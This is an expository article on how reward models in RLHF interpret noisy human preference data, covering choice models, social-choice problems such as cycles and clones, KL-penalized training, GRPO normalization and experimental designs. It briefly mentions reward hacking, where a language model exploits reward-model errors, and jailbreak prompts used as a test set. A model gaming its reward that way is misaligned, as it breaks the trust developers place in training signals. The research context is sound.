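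This problem arises because σ is curved. If the probability of choosing an answer rose linearly with its utility advantage, the average choice frequency would reveal the average advantage, and strong preferences would count in proportion to their strength. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that with any other shape, two populations can produce the same frequencies but have different average utilities.

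Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by the *distortion* of a method, which is the best achievable mean utility divided by the mean utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. With one comparison per user and many possible answers, no method can guarantee less than

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

For a reward model fitted in the standard way, when the language model always gives the highest-scoring answer, they prove that the distortion is at most the square of this number:

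| Precision β | Accuracy at the largest possible gap | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for the standard fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Noisy users are thus easier to serve well on average than precise ones. At a precision of 1, the curve is nearly straight over the whole range of utilities, so little information is lost. The information about preference strength disappears as the noise does, and for users who never err, the distortion of the standard ranking has no upper limit. These are worst cases, and an ordinary population may lose much less. The bound also does not rule out better results from methods that use several comparisons from each user, because they could learn which preferences go together.

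### When majorities go in a circle

In the examples so far, a single set of scores could reproduce the vote on each pair or come close, but sometimes no set of scores can. Suppose a rater has three equally common moods. In the first, the rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst; in the second, B, C, A; and in the third, C, A, B. A beats B in two of the three moods, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. Each mood has a strict ranking, so the cycle appears only when we combine them. The same would happen with three equally large groups of people. The 18th-century French mathematician Condorcet studied such cycles, and *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this one to show the limits of a single reward.

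If all pairs appear equally often, each answer wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry scores are equal. The fitted model predicts an even split for every pair, although the actual split is always two to one. In terms of the earlier projection, the log-odds consist entirely of the circular remainder, so the projection is zero. Equal scores suggest indifference, although the person has a preference between the answers in every mood. If preferences in the first mood were ten times as strong as in the others, A would have the highest mean utility, but the scores would still be equal.

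Adding a duplicate answer can also change the flat reward. Suppose the developers add a paraphrase of A that the rater values exactly as much as A in every mood, so that comparisons between the two split evenly. C beats both versions of A two times in three, while B loses to both equally often. C's average win rate rises to 56 percent and B's falls to 44 percent, which gives scores of about 0.17 for C, 0 for both versions of A and −0.17 for B. C now scores highest and B lowest, although the rater's preferences have not changed. The survey calls this a failure of *clone robustness*. This matters in practice because language models often produce several versions of the same answer. One proposed correction gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but developers must first decide how to measure the similarity between two texts.

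### Learning a spread of utilities

Since one score per answer loses so much, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible utilities. In one version, the utility of answer A follows a normal distribution with mean μ(A) and standard deviation s(A), and the probability of choosing A over B is

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B))/√(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

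where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A second version divides probability among a fixed list of utility levels. Training looks for the distributions that make the recorded choices most probable.

They tested the idea on comparisons collected by Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Combining the two halves without labels turns the rater's instructions into hidden context. They then estimated how much of the variation in utility the answer's text explained. In the normal-distribution version, the figure was 89 percent for the helpfulness data, 77 percent for the harmlessness data and 53 percent for the combination, so the method did detect the missing context.

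The spread also helped against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1 percent of these prompts. The second distributional version did worse when answers were ranked by their mean, preferring the harmful answer for 32.1 percent. But ranking answers by the bottom 1 percent of their distributions, which penalizes any answer that scores very low in some context, reduced this to 13.4 percent. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent.

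This method does not get around the impossibility results. When the normal version predicts that one answer will win most comparisons with another, it always gives that answer the higher mean. If it reproduced the 51.4 percent vote in the 70–30 example, it would therefore assign the option a positive average. For the same reason, it can't represent a cycle. A large spread could reflect careless judgment as easily as conflicting preferences, so the method shows that a score hides some variation more convincingly than it measures what varies.

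### What should the reward summarize?

Micha (2025) argues in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the assumption that people perceive one true value with noise does not fit questions on which they have legitimate differences of opinion. If there were one true value, a reward model would estimate it. On these questions, developers instead have to choose how to combine people's preferences, and if they don't, the fitting procedure determines the combination.

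The most common proposal is to summarize people's preferences by their mean utility. Aouad and colleagues base this on a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under the theorem, social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if individuals and society all evaluate risks by expected utility and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) adds the argument that choices identify each person's rewards only up to an added constant, so a sensible way of combining them should not depend on those constants.

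Suppose one user gives answers A and B rewards of 0 and 3, and another gives them 2 and 1. A rule that helps the worse-off user picks B, because B's lower reward is 1 and A's is 0. Adding 5 to both of the first user's rewards changes none of that user's choices, but the lower rewards become 2 for A and 1 for B, so the rule switches to A. The sum of the rewards favors B by 2 in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums avoid such switches, and they consider equal weights the natural choice.

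This argument depends, however, on measuring each person's utility in units of their noise scale. If two raters value an answer equally but one has a noise scale of 1 and the other a scale of 4, the first, more careful rater gets four times the weight. Without judgment errors there is no such unit, and we can't tell from the choices how to compare the strength of different people's preferences, or of one person's preferences in different moods. People also object to the mean on moral grounds. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to those with the most extreme preferences. The survey gives the example of one answer worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The means are equal, but someone who cares about fairness might prefer the first.

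Majority preference avoids these comparisons of strength, and developers can estimate it from choice frequencies alone. Micha proposes judging methods by whether they satisfy basic principles of voting. The first is that if everybody prefers A to B, A should score higher, and the second is that if the majority votes on all pairs form a ranking that some reward function could produce, the scores should follow it. Bradley-Terry can violate both when the reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features. Violating the first means that a reward model can get a dominance pair backward even though no rater ever does. Micha describes another rule that satisfies both principles, based on how many opponents each answer beats by majority vote.

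Xiao and colleagues defend standard practice on the same grounds. They observe that developers usually pay only one person to label each pair. If every pair of answers to a prompt has exactly one label, the fitted scores rank answers by how many other answers they beat. The scores therefore match any ranking that agrees with all the labels, and any answer that beats every other comes first. When several people label a pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing their votes with the majority choice before fitting, which has the same effect. According to the survey, many developers already use the majority choice.

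In Xiao and colleagues' theorem for single labels, the majority for each pair is just one person's choice. If 60 percent of people agree with a ranking of three answers on each pair, and a different random person labels each pair, all three labels match the ranking only 22 percent of the time. The theorem therefore shows that the scores reflect the collected labels, which is a weaker result than showing that they reflect the public's preferences. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with the majority largely incidental, a by-product of the cost of labeling. A reward model also learns from many similar texts, which effectively gives it many votes on the same kind of comparison, so it should drift back toward ranking by average win rate.

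That ranking also has defenders. The survey explains that it ranks broadly acceptable answers above polarizing ones, which suits a chatbot with a mixed audience. Critics reply that it rewards blandness. Like a majority vote, it would also approve the option in the 70–30 example, so anyone who finds that result unacceptable needs separate information about how strong the preferences are.

A third possibility is to preserve the whole distribution of preferences. If 60 percent of people prefer one of two answers, Xiao and colleagues suggest that a language model should give that answer 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, so that it doesn't ignore the minority. When the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly, choosing answers in proportion to exp(r), where r is the learned reward, reproduces the frequency for every pair. If a thorough answer's reward is 2.2 higher than a short one's,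 for example, the model gives about nine thorough answers for each short one. They prove that an exact match is possible only when the formula holds.

A model that matches the frequencies by picking at random gives a user their preferred answer with probability 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4, or 52 percent, because its pick doesn't depend on who the user is. Always giving the majority answer would give 60 percent of users the answer they prefer. Randomizing makes more sense in a cycle, where any fixed answer would lose a majority vote to some other answer. *Maximal lotteries* randomize only in such cases. They choose a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. For the cycle above, that mixture gives each answer a probability of one third, but an answer that wins every majority vote gets 100 percent. Gölz and colleagues prove that a training method based on this idea, Nash learning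 from human feedback, achieves the lowest distortion possible in their setting.

Developers could also keep several reward models and choose between them when someone uses the system. The survey describes methods that fit a set of rewards whose combined votes match the observed frequencies, and others that adapt the reward to each user. These methods could protect the student who needs to hear about grants, but they would do less for the rater whose preferences change with mood. A model adapted to that rater's history would still give the thorough answer at three in the morning unless the prompt revealed the rater's mood.

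## When the difference changes what an AI system does

If a rater chooses answer A over answer B 75 percent of the time, a Bradley-Terry model scores A higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. On the Fechnerian account, A is better by 1.10 times the noise scale. On the trembling-hand account, A is better by an unknown amount, and the rater chooses at random half the time (a tremble rate of 0.5), so a quarter of the choices are wrong. On the random-preference account, A is better in three quarters of the rater's moods and worse in the rest, by unknown amounts.

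Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, call a 75 percent choice rate a "quantifiable weak preference". They think training on it can be defensible if the rater gives legitimate considerations different weight in different contexts. But they warn that random utility models cannot distinguish this rater from one who has no real preference, or who reacts to irrelevant features such as the order of the answers. In all these cases, the reward model scores the answer chosen more often higher by the same amount, and the next stage of training uses that difference.

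### From a reward gap to a choice of answers

In that stage, developers train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it was beforehand. A policy π gives each answer y to a prompt a probability π(y). If π₀ is the reference policy and β is the size of the penalty for leaving it, the objective for one prompt is

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

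The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this into the objective, π₀ cancels and what remains is

β ln Z − β Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y)/π*(y)).

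The first term does not depend on π. The sum is the divergence of π from π*, so the objective is highest when π = π*. Raheja and Pochhi explain that direct preference optimization starts from the same formula and solves it for the reward in terms of the policy.

The trained model's odds of giving A over B are thus the reference odds times exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). With a gap of 1.10, the model gives A this often:

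| Penalty β | Reference picks A 50% of the time | Reference picks A 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 84% |
| 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 96% |

If the rater's inconsistency comes from misjudgments or slips, A is the better answer every time. The only reason to give B a quarter or a tenth of the time is then the penalty, which might protect the model's fluency or limit the damage from errors in the reward model. On the Fechnerian account, developers can weigh a known gap against that penalty, but the gap is measured in units of noise. If the rater became twice as careful, the gap would double to 2.2, and at β = 1 the model would give A 90 percent of the time instead of 75 percent, although A would be worth no more than before. On the trembling-hand account, the true gap could be tiny or enormous, so the data do not support any particular compromise.

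Random preferences could justify the 75 percent if the aim is for the model's answers to mirror the rater's moods. But the two match only if the model starts out equally likely to give A or B and β = 1. The 90 percent at β = 0.5 doesn't correspond to anything in the rater's moods, and developers who wanted to please the rater in as many moods as possible would have the model always give A. Without the penalty, the model would always give A on any account of the rater's choices. Raheja and Pochhi discuss this outcome as *preference collapse*, but it is a fault only if the choices of B expressed real preferences.

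### What training can ignore

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward leave the resulting behavior the same. They consider an agent that moves through a series of states s by taking actions a. Let R′ be the altered reward and γ the discount rate, which reduces the weight of later rewards. The optimal policies stay the same if and only if there is a function Ψ such that, for every state and action,

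E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and Ψ(s) is the new value of being in state s.

If the agent answers one prompt and stops, there is no later state to value, and the condition becomes R′(y) ≤ Ψ, with equality only for the answers that were originally best. Everything below the top can change, even its order. Picking the best of several sampled answers is slightly more demanding, because the overall best may not be in the sample, but it still requires only the right order. The three accounts therefore lead to the same behavior in these cases as long as they agree on which answer is better. (With random preferences, "better" depends on how developers choose to combine the moods.)

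With the penalty, far fewer changes to the rewards leave behavior the same. For policies that trade reward against randomness, Skalse and colleagues prove that even multiplying all rewards by a constant changes behavior. When there is one answer per prompt, the only change that has no effect is adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to that prompt. The formula for π* implies the same for any reference policy that gives every answer a nonzero probability. If the Bradley-Terry formula is true, comparisons determine rewards up to exactly such a constant for each prompt, but Skalse and colleagues caution that this result relies heavily on the precise form of the noise.

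Developers can correct for a wrong overall noise scale by adjusting β, since doubling both the reward gaps and β leaves the policy unchanged. For this reason, Aouad and colleagues accept estimates of average preferences that are correct only up to a positive multiple. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly finds that, when learning from observed behavior, a wrong noise scale does not change the inferred ranking of policies. However, according to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), many common methods cannot tolerate even a small error about how much a person discounts the future. A single β also cannot undo a distortion that varies between prompts, or one that shrinks large gaps more than small ones, as trembles do.

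### Sums and risks

An agent that plans a trip might add up the rewards for each part of it. Suppose a slightly better flight and a slightly better hotel are each worth 2 noise units more than the default, and a much better flight is worth 5 more. If the rater has a tremble rate of 0.1 and compares each option only with the default, the fitted gaps are 1.68, 1.68 and 2.82. The two small improvements then score 3.36 together, so the agent would choose them over the much better flight, even though they are worth 4 in total and the flight is worth 5. The agent makes this mistake even though the reward model ranks every flight and hotel correctly.

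Adding gaps can also mislead when preferences vary. If a rater favors the better flight in 75 percent of moods and the better hotel in 75 percent, the two gaps sum to 2.2, which corresponds to a choice rate of 90 percent. But the rater might dislike both changes in the same quarter of moods, perhaps because of worries about money, and would then favor the combination in only 75 percent of moods.

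The same distortion also affects risky choices. Consider three answers worth 0, 2 and 5. An even chance of the best or the worst is worth 2.5 on average, more than a guaranteed 2. With the fitted scores, the gamble is worth 1.41 and the guaranteed answer 1.68, so the system would choose the guaranteed answer. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between gambles determine the total reward of each outcome up to a constant and a positive multiple, so any distortion beyond adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number will change some of these choices. Even an undistorted Fechnerian gap may be the wrong quantity here, because it measures how reliably a rater can tell two answers apart, which need not be proportional to the risks the rater would take to get the better one.

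### One prompt against another

The noise scale can also determine which prompts improve most. The earlier birthday messages and lease summaries had equal true gaps, but the fitted gap was 1 for the messages and 0.25 for the summaries. If the model starts out equally likely to give either response and β = 1, training would make it give the better message 73 percent of the time and the better summary 56 percent of the time. Similarly, if raters judge harmlessness with twice as much noise as helpfulness, adding the two rewards gives harmlessness half the weight it should have.

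Noisy judgments can also slow training by reducing the variance of the reward. Halving every gap between rewards cuts the variance to a quarter. Razin and colleagues note that developers commonly normalize rewards to remove differences in scale between reward models. One overall adjustment does not remove differences in scale between prompts, but group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, adjusts each prompt separately. It samples a group of answers to the prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer.

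*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by a positive number leaves the advantages unchanged, so differences in noise scale between prompts don't affect this step. With only two answers, the advantages depend only on which one scored higher, according to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026). In larger groups, they also depend on the spacing between scores. True values of 0, 2 and 5 give advantages of −0.93, −0.13 and 1.06, while the trembling rater's fitted scores of 0, 1.68 and 2.82 give −1.06, 0.13 and 0.93. Training on the fitted scores would slightly encourage the middle answer instead of slightly discouraging it.

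GRPO's normalization replaces one arbitrary weighting of prompts with another. If seven answers in a group of eight tie and the other scores higher by any amount, its advantage is 2.47 and theirs are −0.35. A difference no larger than the reward model's error can therefore have as much influence as a large, real improvement. For tasks with right and wrong answers, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that a prompt the model solves 5 or 95 percent of the time gets more than twice the weight of one it solves half the time.

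### Combining reward models

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) compares two answers that a developer scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The first beats a reference answer 90 percent of the time on each measure. The second beats the reference 45 percent of the time on helpfulness and 99 percent on harmlessness. The raw Bradley-Terry gaps add up to about 4.4 for each answer, so the second answer's excellent harmlessness score makes up for its mediocre helpfulness.

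One proposal is to replace each reward with ln σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the reward of the reference answer. This is the logarithm of the probability that an answer beats the reference, so adding two of them multiplies the probabilities. The products are 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second, and with β = 1, training favors the first by 1.8 to 1. The transformation also reduces the reward for improving answers that are already good. Going from a 99 percent win rate to 99.9 percent multiplies an answer's odds by 10 under the raw reward and by only 1.01 under the transformed reward.

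This makes sense if preferences vary, because the first answer is then better on both counts in 81 percent of moods, assuming the two judgments are independent. On the Fechnerian account, though, going from 99 to 99.9 percent is an improvement of 2.3 noise units, as large as going from 50 to 91 percent, and the transformation nearly erases it. Zihao Wang and colleagues reply that people would see little difference between two such good answers, and that a learned reward probably cannot measure it reliably. In their experiments, the transformed sum gave better results than the raw sum at every strength of penalty. Part of the improvement may come from less *reward hacking*, in which a language model exploits errors in the reward model, so the results do not show which account is right.

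The accounts also differ when people choose from more than two answers. Suppose a rater wants an informative answer in 75 percent of moods and a concise one in the rest, and must choose from three similar informative answers and one concise answer. The rater then chooses each of the four 25 percent of the time, so the fitted gap falls from 1.10 to zero. If the inconsistency came from independent errors of judgment, the rater would choose each informative answer 30 percent of the time and the concise one 10 percent, and the gap would still be 1.10. In an experiment of this kind, Xu and colleagues found that the learned reward favored concise answers from GPT-3.5 even though a large majority preferred the informative ones from GPT-4. They consider the problem minor when developers collect ordinary pairwise comparisons and then maximize the reward.

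### How much a wrong error model matters in practice

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a nearly correct model of human behavior can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. But their example requires a person whose biases affect exactly the actions in the data. Under a milder assumption, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/c times the divergence between the true and assumed behavior, where c measures how sharply the log-probability of a choice curves as the reward parameters change.

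For Bradley-Terry, this curvature is 0.25 at a reward gap of zero but only 0.007 at a gap of 5, so the guarantee is weak for nearly unanimous pairs. For example, when the true gap is 7, a tremble rate of 1 percent lowers the choice rate only from 99.9 to 99.4 percent but shrinks the fitted gap to 5.1.

A wrong model of people's errors can also harm reward inference more than the errors themselves do. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated a learner that inferred rewards from people with biases such as short-sightedness. The results suffered far more when the learner assumed these people made ordinary logistic errors than when it modeled their biases correctly.

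The most direct recent test with language models is by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. Their proposed loss is equivalent to the tremble likelihood, up to a constant that does not affect the fit. They trained reward models on existing comparisons, some with additional random flips, and used each model to pick the best of 20 answers. GPT-5 then compared the chosen answer with the language model's default answer. Each cell below gives the win rate with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, then the win rate with the tremble likelihood.

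| Language model and task | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 80.0%, 81.4% | 78.3%, 78.9% | 69.7%, 72.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4%, 82.8% | 76.4%, 83.2% | 69.1%, 77.5% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 63.4%, 67.6% | 55.5%, 61.8% | 43.9%, 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3%, 81.5% | 76.2%, 80.0% | 63.3%, 71.6% |

When reward models picked the best of 20 answers, the choice of error model changed the win rate by 0.6 to 6.8 points with 20 percent of labels flipped, and by 2.9 to 14.3 points with 40 percent flipped. This selection uses only the order of the scores, so smaller gaps between scores cannot explain the difference. The ordinary reward models probably fitted some of the wrong labels and so misranked some answers. The effect was often larger in direct preference optimization, where the gaps directly affect the policy.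 For Llama on dialogue with 40 percent of labels flipped, the win rate was 69.8 percent with the ordinary loss and 85.6 percent with the tremble likelihood.

The tremble likelihood also helped when nobody had added any flips. With another data set, it raised the win rate by 10.3 points for a reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. In direct preference optimization, the gain was 14.1 points for Llama on summaries. These results do not establish that the original labels contained many slips, because a loss that gives less weight to surprising choices could help for other reasons. Jialiang Wang and colleagues also treated the flip rate as a setting to tune, and they assumed in their theory that one answer in every pair is truly preferred.

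Other experiments suggest that modest errors do little damage. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), making 25 percent of the labels random lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, only from 84.3 to 80.4 percent. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* found that raising the noise scale by 10 percent in a simulated grid world did not affect the trained agent's performance, but doubling it did.

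Accuracy can hide larger changes in the rewards. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped labels in 160,800 training comparisons. Swapping 10 percent lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but swapping 16 percent halved the average reward gap for a small reward model, and swapping 33 percent halved it for a larger one. With half of the labels swapped, the data contained no information about preferences, and picking the best of up to 64 answers gave no real improvement. The reward model's scores still rose as the number of candidates grew, so developers who watched only those scores would have seen apparent progress.

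The effect of wrong labels also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the smaller model changed its preferred answer in 40 percent of test pairs, compared with 23 percent when the swaps affected the pairs with the largest gaps. Fechnerian errors are most common on close pairs, but a Fechnerian rater gets even the closest pairs right about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every close pair selected. The result therefore doesn't show that Fechnerian errors are more harmful than trembles.

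## Designs that separate the accounts

Preference datasets usually contain one label per pair and don't identify the rater. Developers can learn from these labels how often people choose A over B, but not why the choices differ. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe possible explanations for an even split. Every rater might waver between the two answers, or half of them might always choose A and the other half B. Raters might also have no preference and pick at random because the form has no button for a tie. If two explanations predict the same choice frequencies, any test that uses only these labels to tell them apart will be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

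The simplest addition is to ask some raters the same question twice. Let c be the probability that a given rater chooses A. If c varies between raters, two raters disagree with each other more often than one rater contradicts themselves, and Saravanan and colleagues show that the excess is twice the variance of c. In both of the earlier crowds of 100, two raters picked at random disagree 18 percent of the time. The excess is zero in the crowd of waverers, who contradict themselves just as often, and 18 points in the crowd with settled opinions, who never contradict themselves.

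Asking each rater the same question twice separates inconsistency within people from disagreement between them. It doesn't show whether a rater who changed their choice had misjudged an answer, selected the wrong one by accident or changed mood. A mood that lasted through both questions would also be counted as a settled opinion.

### Three options instead of two

Raters who disagree can also cancel each other out. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the text, and that choices follow the logistic formula. If half the raters have weights β and the other half have the opposite weights −β, the choice rate for a pair with feature difference x is

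½σ(βx) + ½σ(−βx) = ½.

Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if nobody cared about any of the features. More labels of the same kind would never reveal the two camps.

Having raters choose from three answers reveals two camps with opposite preferences. Suppose length is the only feature, the camps are the same size and give it weights of 2 and −2, and the answers have lengths of −1, 0 and 1 on some scale. Indifferent raters would choose each answer a third of the time. The two camps together would choose the long answer 44 percent of the time, the short one 44 percent and the medium one 12 percent.

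The difference comes from the shape of the choice formulas. For small x, the logistic function is

σ(βx) = 1/2 + βx/4 − β³x³/48 + …

Apart from the constant, it contains only odd powers of β. The average over raters therefore depends on the averages of β, β³ and so on, which are all zero for two opposite camps of equal size. If a rater chooses between one answer with feature x and two with feature 0, the probability of choosing the first is

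exp(βx)/(exp(βx) + 2) = 1/3 + 2βx/9 + β²x²/27 + …

The average of β² now affects the frequencies, so we can use them to estimate how widely the raters' weights vary. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues that one choice per person among three options is enough to determine the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that the features vary sufficiently, including near zero, that they be unrelated to who sees them, and that the distribution not have extremely heavy tails.

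In a test with simulated personalities, 30 percent of users had one set of weights, 30 percent had the opposite set and 40 percent had a third. Each user made a single choice. When users chose from three phrases, the trained models predicted the preferences of each opposed group with 58 percent accuracy, compared with 52 and 55 percent when users chose from two. Models trained with the true group labels reached 76 and 77 percent, so in practice the method fell far short of the theoretical result. For the remaining group, accuracy was slightly lower with three options than with two.

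Pairs can also suffice if each rater labels many different ones, but the number each rater labels must grow with the number of features. Neither method establishes which account is right, because the distribution of weights could describe differences between people or one person's changing moods, and the theorem assumes logistic errors.

### Repeats after a delay

In exact repeats, a rater sees the same pair again, ideally days later, with the answers in swapped positions. Someone who always clicks on the left would then reverse every time. Reversals on a single pair can't separate the accounts, as the example about sleep showed.

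Comparing reversal rates across pairs helps test whether a rater is trembling. A trembling rater reverses equally often on every pair, while a Fechnerian rater reverses less often as the difference in value between the options grows. With random preferences, the reversal rate is zero if the rater prefers the same option in every mood and 50 percent if the moods are evenly split. Widely varying reversal rates are therefore evidence against pure trembling, but they are consistent with both Fechnerian noise and random preferences.

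Raters will look more consistent than they are if they remember their earlier answers, and less consistent if they vary their choices on purpose. A longer delay between repeated questions reduces both problems but gives people more time to change their minds permanently.

### Dominance pairs and graded gaps

For text, developers can make a dominance pair by copying an answer and adding an error that no reader would want, such as a wrong total in a sum. Making the tone more casual would not work, since some people might prefer it. As with the misspelled copy, the random-preference account predicts that people never choose the flawed version, and the trembling-hand account predicts that they choose it at the usual error rate. The noisy-judgment account predicts that they choose it often when the error is small, unless misreadings affect both versions equally and cancel out.

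Frequent mistakes on this test show that random preference can't be the whole explanation, but finding none would be consistent with either random preferences or shared misjudgments. Zero mistakes in 300 comparisons would put the true mistake rate below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

The main confound is that raters may not notice the fault. Developers could check this by taking a random half of the pairs and highlighting the words that differ. The highlighting should prevent mistakes by raters who would otherwise overlook the fault, but not by those who click without looking.

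A natural extension is to vary the number of planted faults. If each fault lowers the value of an answer by half a noise unit, the predicted shares of wrong choices are as follows:

| Faults in the worse copy | Fechnerian | Trembling hand, ω = 0.2 | Random preference | Fechnerian plus trembles, ω = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 10% | 0% | 39% |
| 2 | 27% | 10% | 0% | 29% |
| 4 | 12% | 10% | 0% | 16% |
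| 8 | 2% | 10% | 0% | 7% |

With both kinds of error, the curve falls and then levels off at ω/2, which gives an estimate of the tremble rate.

Graded gaps are much less informative when the answers involve a trade-off. Suppose researchers ask a rater to choose between a short answer and a thorough one, and keep adding irrelevant sentences to the thorough one. On the random-preference account, each mood has its own tipping point at which the thorough answer becomes too long, so the share of times the rater chooses it falls gradually. If the tipping points follow a logistic distribution, the curve is identical to the Fechnerian one. Researchers also need to measure the gaps independently of the choices. If they infer the gaps from how reliably people choose, reliability will rise with the gap by construction.

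### All the pairs from a triple

Comparing three answers in all three pairs allows tests that don't require knowing the gaps between them. Suppose P(A, B), the probability of choosing A over B, and P(B, C) are both at least one half. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires P(A, C) to be at least one half. The *moderate* version requires it to be at least the smaller of P(A, B) and P(B, C), and the *strong* version at least the larger.

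A Fechnerian rater with constant noise must satisfy the strong version, because the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the gaps that make it up. Random preferences need not satisfy even the weak version, as the earlier example of Condorcet's cycle showed. They must instead satisfy the *triangle inequality*,

P(A, B) + P(B, C) ≤ 1 + P(A, C).

A person who ranks A above B and B above C in a given mood also ranks A above C in that mood. If they prefer A to B in 90 percent of moods and B to C in 90 percent, they must have both preferences in at least 80 percent, so P(A, C) can't be lower than 80 percent.

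The table gives five sets of choice rates and the accounts that could produce each one. "Constant noise" means that the choice rate rises steadily with the difference in value between the two options, along the same curve for every pair, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Fechnerian, constant noise | Fechnerian, noise varies by pair | Trembling hand | Random preference |
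|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 90% | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 60% | 88% | 60% | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | no | no | no | yes |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | no | yes | no | no |

Varying noise is the most troublesome confound. The third row is close to Xing's three-candidate example, where uneven attention and changing moods produced nearly the same frequencies. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, analyze a more disciplined kind of variation. Their model divides the gap in value by d, a measure of how different the two options are. Since d behaves like a distance, d(A, C) is at most d(A, B) + d(B, C). For a rater who values A over B over C, it follows that

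(v(A) − v(C))/d(A, C) ≥ (v(A) − v(B) + v(B) − v(C))/(d(A, B) + d(B, C)).

The right side is at least as large as the smaller of the ratios for A with B and B with C, so moderate transitivity must hold. This excludes the last row of the table, which would require noise that varies more freely. He and Natenzon also show that some versions of their model are random utility models, so no test on triples can always distinguish their model from a random utility model.

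Adding trembles to random preferences moves all three probabilities toward one half and can't cause a violation of the triangle inequality. A clear violation is therefore strong evidence against random preferences, with or without trembles. A default, such as a liking for familiar formatting, is harder to rule out because it can produce almost any pattern if it varies between pairs.

### Choices within one sitting

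Choice rates for separate pairs can also hide what a person chose on each occasion. If a rater preferred A over B, B over C, and C over A in half of the sittings and reversed all three choices in the other half, the choice rate for each pair would be 50% and every condition above would hold. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum has raised this objection to tests based on choice rates, and his *true-and-error* tests use combinations of answers instead.

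The procedure is to ask each question twice in a sitting, separated by other questions, and to repeat the whole set in later sittings. The model assumes that a rater has one true preference throughout a sitting and reports the opposite with probability e, independently each time. This error could be a misjudgment or a slip. If the true preference favors A in a share p of sittings, then:

- two answers in the same sitting differ with probability 2e(1 − e), whatever p is;
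- two answers in different sittings differ with probability 2q(1 − q), where q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

For a rater who prefers the thorough answer in nine sittings out of ten and makes errors 5 percent of the time, the reversal rate is 9.5 percent within a sitting and 24 percent between sittings. If the preference never changed, the two rates would be equal.

If raters rarely reverse their choices within a sitting, they might only be remembering their earlier answers. To check, researchers can test the same trade-off with different prompts. Suppose a rater compares thorough and short answers to questions about sleep, back pain and headaches, and chooses the short answer 10 percent of the time on each question. If one mood determines all the choices in a sitting, the rater should choose all three short answers in 10 percent of sittings, compared with 0.1 percent if the choices are independent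 errors. Fatigue could also make the choices agree, since a tired rater might skim all the thorough answers and undervalue each one.

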